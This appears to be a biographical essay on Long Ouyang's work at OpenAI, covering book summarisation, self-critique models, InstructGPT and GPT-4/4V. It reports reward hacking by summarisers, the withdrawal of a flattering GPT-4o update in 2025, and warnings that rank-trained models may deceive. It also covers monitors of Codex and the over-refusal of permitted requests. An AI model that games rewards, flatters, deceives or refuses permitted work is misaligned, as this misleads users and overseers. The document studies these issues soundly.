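To test the model, pairs of labellers read the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. They wrote their own summaries and rated the model's out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human summary, and only about 15% scored five. On average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They often contained the important events but left out key details or read like a list.

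According to the paper's abstract, the model matched human quality for about 5% of books. But raters scored individual summaries, and each version of the model wrote three per book, so a good score could come from one lucky attempt at a book that the model summarised badly the other two times.

The shortcut can hide omissions. If the summary of chapter two leaves out a clue that explains the ending, a labeller who sees only the chapter summaries cannot know that anything is missing. Ratings for whole-book summaries were lower than those for any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues put down to errors building up from one round to the next.

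Feedback on the later stages also brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the opening part of each book, up to the first summary of summaries, did about as well as one trained on every stage. The last large model the team trained on every stage was noticeably worse than the one before it. The experiment shows that people can supervise a long task in pieces, but it gives less reason to think that supervising the highest stages improved the result.

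The project helped to answer the objection to the 2020 results. This time the same trained labellers wrote the example summaries and made the comparisons. For short passages, a model trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 examples, and each comparison took a third as long to collect as an example. With half as much data, the two methods performed about equally, so comparisons became more valuable once the model already wrote reasonable summaries.

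Wu and Ouyang contributed equally, according to the paper's credit note. Christiano and Jan Leike managed the team, now called Alignment. Leike took over the team when Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research. An online bibliography titled *Long Ouyang* lists one other paper from 2021, on WebGPT, a model that answers questions using a web browser.

### Models that point out their own mistakes

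Chapter summaries help labellers who have no time to read a book, but labellers who have the text can still overlook errors. To help with this, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write short criticisms of an answer. Ouyang was the fifth of seven authors, after three equal contributors (William Saunders, Catherine Yeh and Wu) and Steven Bills.

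The task was to answer a question about a text, such as what a story's setting is. In one example, the answer was a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention a video game, because the story is about Minecraft. The models learned to write critiques by imitating ones that labellers had written.

In the main experiment, labellers tried to find as many flaws as they could in an answer. Half of them worked alone, while the others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The answers came from the same model, from people doing their best, or from people who had deliberately planted a subtle error. Labellers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws.

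| | Without help | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading answers that their writers judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written answers in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written answers, out of seven | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Labellers might have accepted bad critiques simply because they were on the screen. The planted flaws are the most convincing part of the evidence because the people who planted them knew what they were and could check. They also judged almost the same share of critiques valid in both groups. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though labellers found more serious ones too.

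Saunders and colleagues also asked whether the models could explain all the problems they could detect. They had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In one, the model picked the answer it considered less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each critique was, and the researchers chose the answer with the milder critique. If the model's own choice is better on average, the model is probably detecting problems that its critiques don't convey.

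This happened with the summaries and with a type of logic puzzle, but choosing by critique worked better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. For the summaries, the gap stayed about the same as the models became more capable, so greater capability alone did not make them better at explaining what they could detect.

Part of the gap may have a less worrying explanation, which is that a model might detect a careless labeller's style and predict that the answer is poor without identifying any particular mistake. The researchers also had to rely on labellers to judge quality, although their experiment showed how much labellers miss.

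The task was not very hard either, taking people about ten minutes at most. The models were trained only to imitate human critiques, so they were not rewarded for being persuasive. A critic trained with RLHF on labellers' approval might learn to write convincing objections to good answers, much as the summarisers of 2020 learned to get high scores from a faulty reward model.

OpenAI now uses AI to check AI in its daily work. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, describes systems that review the code and monitor the actions of Codex, its programming agent. The advertisement is evidence that OpenAI uses these systems, but not of how many mistakes they catch. In another advertisement, OpenAI describes research on "model confessions", which trains models to report honestly, after answering, where they fell short. Rewarding models for admitting these faults addresses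 the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured.

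## InstructGPT and later roles, from 2022

GPT-3 could write fluently, but it had learned only to predict how text on the internet continues. To get a summary, users might show it several articles with summaries, then add a new article and "tldr". In Arize AI's January 2023 interview, *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Ouyang described this as tricking the model into doing useful work. Once customers could use GPT-3, some members of the Alignment team thought of applying the methods they had tested on summaries to the model. Ryan Lowe, who was interviewed alongside Ouyang, said that Paul Christiano wrote the original proposal.

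*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented a family of models called InstructGPT. Ouyang is listed first of 20 authors. A footnote lists nine of them, including Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Christiano, as primary authors, and Lowe and Jan Leike as the team leads. It does not include how the nine divided the work.

### From summaries to any request

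The team kept the three steps it had used for summaries: training a model to imitate human answers, fitting a reward model to human judgements, and applying reinforcement learning. The biggest change was in what people asked for. Only 4.2% of customers' requests were for summaries. Almost half were for new writing, such as a story about a bear that makes friends with a seal at the beach, and others were for ideas, advice or conversation.

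At first the team had few such requests to train on, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. About 40 labellers, hired through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, therefore wrote both requests and answers. OpenAI trained a first model on these answers and released it for testing in early 2021. Customers tried it on a web page that warned them OpenAI might use their requests for training, and those requests supplied most of the later data.

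| Training data | Requests written by labellers | Requests from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers to imitate | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Requests for reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Most of the example answers therefore responded to invented requests, while most of the rankings concerned real ones.

Labellers saw only a user's request and had to work out from it what the user wanted. In the final evaluation, their instructions told them to value an answer to the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". Ouyang had set almost the same goal for the 2015 grant, but planned to reach it with an explicit model of the user. With InstructGPT, the labellers inferred the user's meaning, and the reward model was trained on their judgements.

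Labellers also ranked between four and nine answers at once instead of comparing two. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to learn from, and ranking nine gives 36. But each answer appears in several pairs, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples too closely to judge new ones well. They solved this by keeping the pairs from each ranking together and averaging their loss.

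The last change dealt with a side effect. After reinforcement learning, the models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that a high one would tempt developers to use unaligned models. They added a term to the quantity that training maximises:

E[ R(x, y) ] + γ E_pretrain[ log π_RL(x) ]

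The first part is the average of the reward R from the summarisation work, including its penalty for drifting from the starting model, but x now stands for a request and y for an answer. The second part, which is new, rewards the model for giving a high probability to passages from GPT-3's original training text, to help it stay good at predicting ordinary text. The researchers set this part's weight, γ, to 27.8.

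They set β, the strength of the drift penalty, at only 0.02. In the ideal solution, a one-point advantage in reward would then multiply an answer's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the penalty alone would do little to restrain a fully optimised model. The researchers tried raising β to protect the model's other skills, but the reward fell considerably and scores on two reading tests never fully recovered. The new term worked better, although InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on those two tests and on translation.

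### What improved and what did not

Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when researchers put some well-chosen examples before each request, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

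GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so it was easy to outperform. For a fairer comparison, Ouyang and colleagues trained copies of it on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and answering questions, which made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

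The labellers might have liked the kind of answer they had taught the model to give. The researchers recruited other labellers who had produced none of the training data, and this second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That rules out the possibility that the model was only fitted to the quirks of the 40 original labellers, though the new ones came from the same two companies and may have had similar tastes.

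InstructGPT also invented facts less often. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided, it added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, is less clear. In the paper's introduction, the researchers report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section they call the improvements "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, for pointing out that its automatic scores exaggerated the gains, so the more modest description is probably safer.

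Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instruction. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

InstructGPT showed about as much bias as GPT-3. The researchers tested for bias with pairs of sentences designed to reveal stereotypes, checking whether the model assigned one sentence in each pair a higher probability than the other. Telling InstructGPT to be respectful made the difference in probability larger.

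The model also made odd mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the idea. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused the second mistake by telling labellers to reward humility, which may have taught the reward model to favour hedged answers even where the answer was obvious.

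### The case for a cheap step

Ouyang and colleagues argued that aligning a model took little computation compared with building it. The extra training that turned GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Labellers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. They concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than spending more on larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

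They also hoped people would not have to supervise every kind of task. More than 96% of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT began the story. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code, though its answer in the paper's example was not quite right. This evidence is thin because the researchers chose the examples to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred.

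The researchers also argued that alignment research had mostly been theoretical or confined to small artificial problems, while InstructGPT brought it to a product with real customers, whose use of it would show what worked. They acknowledged that working on current models does not directly address problems that arise only with systems more capable than people.

The argument from cost is persuasive for the problem they had, a model that did not do what its users asked. But labellers could read most of the answers and tell which was better. The 2% figure is a poor guide to the cost of supervising work that labellers cannot judge, a difficulty Ouyang raised in the interview. Ouyang thought models might be able to review proposed changes to a program in a year or two, but a labeller might need a long time to check such a review or be unable to. Ouyang's answer was to build AI systems that help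 people evaluate other AI systems, as the team had begun to do with critiques. Another idea was to supervise the process a model follows rather than the outcome, for example by breaking a large task into parts that people can check more easily.

### Whose preferences?

The paper's section "Who are we aligning to?" describes a fairly small group. The labellers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. The researchers also shaped the result by writing the instructions and settling difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied the requests, but for most of the project OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

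Any two labellers in this group agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and to save money the researchers usually had only one person judge each request. The reward model therefore could not distinguish a widely shared preference from one labeller's opinion. The researchers thought it might be right to give more weight to labellers from a minority group when an answer mainly affects that group, but they did not try this.

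They did not claim to have found the right people to ask. They wrote that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values. Lowe said in the interview that OpenAI did not want to become a "moral dictator". Who should choose the labellers and write their instructions remains an open question that better training methods cannot settle.

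### Harmful requests and flattery

Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually did what users asked even when this could cause harm. This was partly their choice, since they had labellers put helpfulness first during training and prioritise truth and avoiding harm only in the final evaluation. The researchers planned to teach later models to refuse some requests, but warned that such models might also refuse harmless ones.

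OpenAI's later models got better at refusing forbidden requests but still mishandled some permitted ones. For GPT-4, the company added rewards for refusing harmful requests and for answering acceptable ones, and the model responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a test of whether GPT-4o, which accepts speech as input, would identify people by their voices. It was supposed to refuse unless the recording was a famous quotation. The released version refused correctly 98% of the time but handled permitted requests correctly only 83% of the time.

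Flattery is harder to fix with a list of forbidden requests. Lowe warned in the interview that a model trained on rankings learns to produce "outputs that sound good to humans", and that more powerful models might find deceptive ways to do this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

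The incident confirms part of Lowe's warning. Users rated replies to their own messages, often about their own ideas, so they had a reason to reward praise. InstructGPT's labellers judged replies to strangers' messages and were given written instructions. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding users' immediate approval than against using trained labellers. But labellers can also prefer an answer for the wrong reasons, as the hedging about the pumpkin suggests.

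OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5* that it had reduced flattery in its next major model. GPT-5 also included a router that chooses which version of the model answers each request. OpenAI trains the router on people's preferences and measured correctness, which gives it some protection against answers that merely please.

Training after the initial stage has also expanded well beyond the InstructGPT recipe. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates the change at OpenAI to mid-2023, when the RLSlow project produced the first results that convinced its researchers they could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in a chain of thought before answering. Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that these models can operate computers and carry out research projects, so a labeller comparing a few short answers sees only a small part of what they do.

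### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and after

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022 as a sibling of InstructGPT. The company said ChatGPT could admit mistakes, challenge false premises and reject inappropriate requests. InstructGPT had been weak at the last two. Zhou (2026), in *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT*, attributes ChatGPT's large improvement over GPT-3 to the training pipeline.

Lowe pointed out in the interview that the GPT-3.5 model underlying ChatGPT had been available since much earlier in 2022, but became popular only when people could use it for free as an assistant. Ouyang was still telling listeners that InstructGPT was open to the public, because few people knew. This supports Christiano's view that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was conversational and easy to use.

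Ouyang spent part of this period explaining the work to other engineers. Scale AI's *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022) advertised a talk and audience Q&A with Ouyang that September. Two months later, Andresen's *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022) described Ouyang as a research scientist who was still looking for ways to use human feedback. Deep Papers' *ChatGPT and InstructGPT* (2023), the podcast version of the interview with Lowe, came out on 18 January 2023 and gave Ouyang the same job title.

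For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Ouyang led the collection of data for instruction following. Ouyang also worked on the data for the model's initial training and on the infrastructure for handling data in the later stages. OpenAI credits Ouyang alone with the alignment data for GPT-4's ability to understand images.

That work led to a larger role on GPT-4V, which let ChatGPT users ask questions about pictures. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) lists Ouyang as "Alignment data lead", one of five people who led parts of the research. Stephanie Lin and Chong Zhang worked with Ouyang on the alignment data, which probably consisted of example answers and human judgements like those for InstructGPT. Ouyang also contributed to the model's test data and to the later stages of its training.

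The 2023 GPT-4V credit is the last clear description of Ouyang's role at OpenAI. Ouyang's current position is undocumented, and it is unclear whether Ouyang still worked at OpenAI in December 2026.
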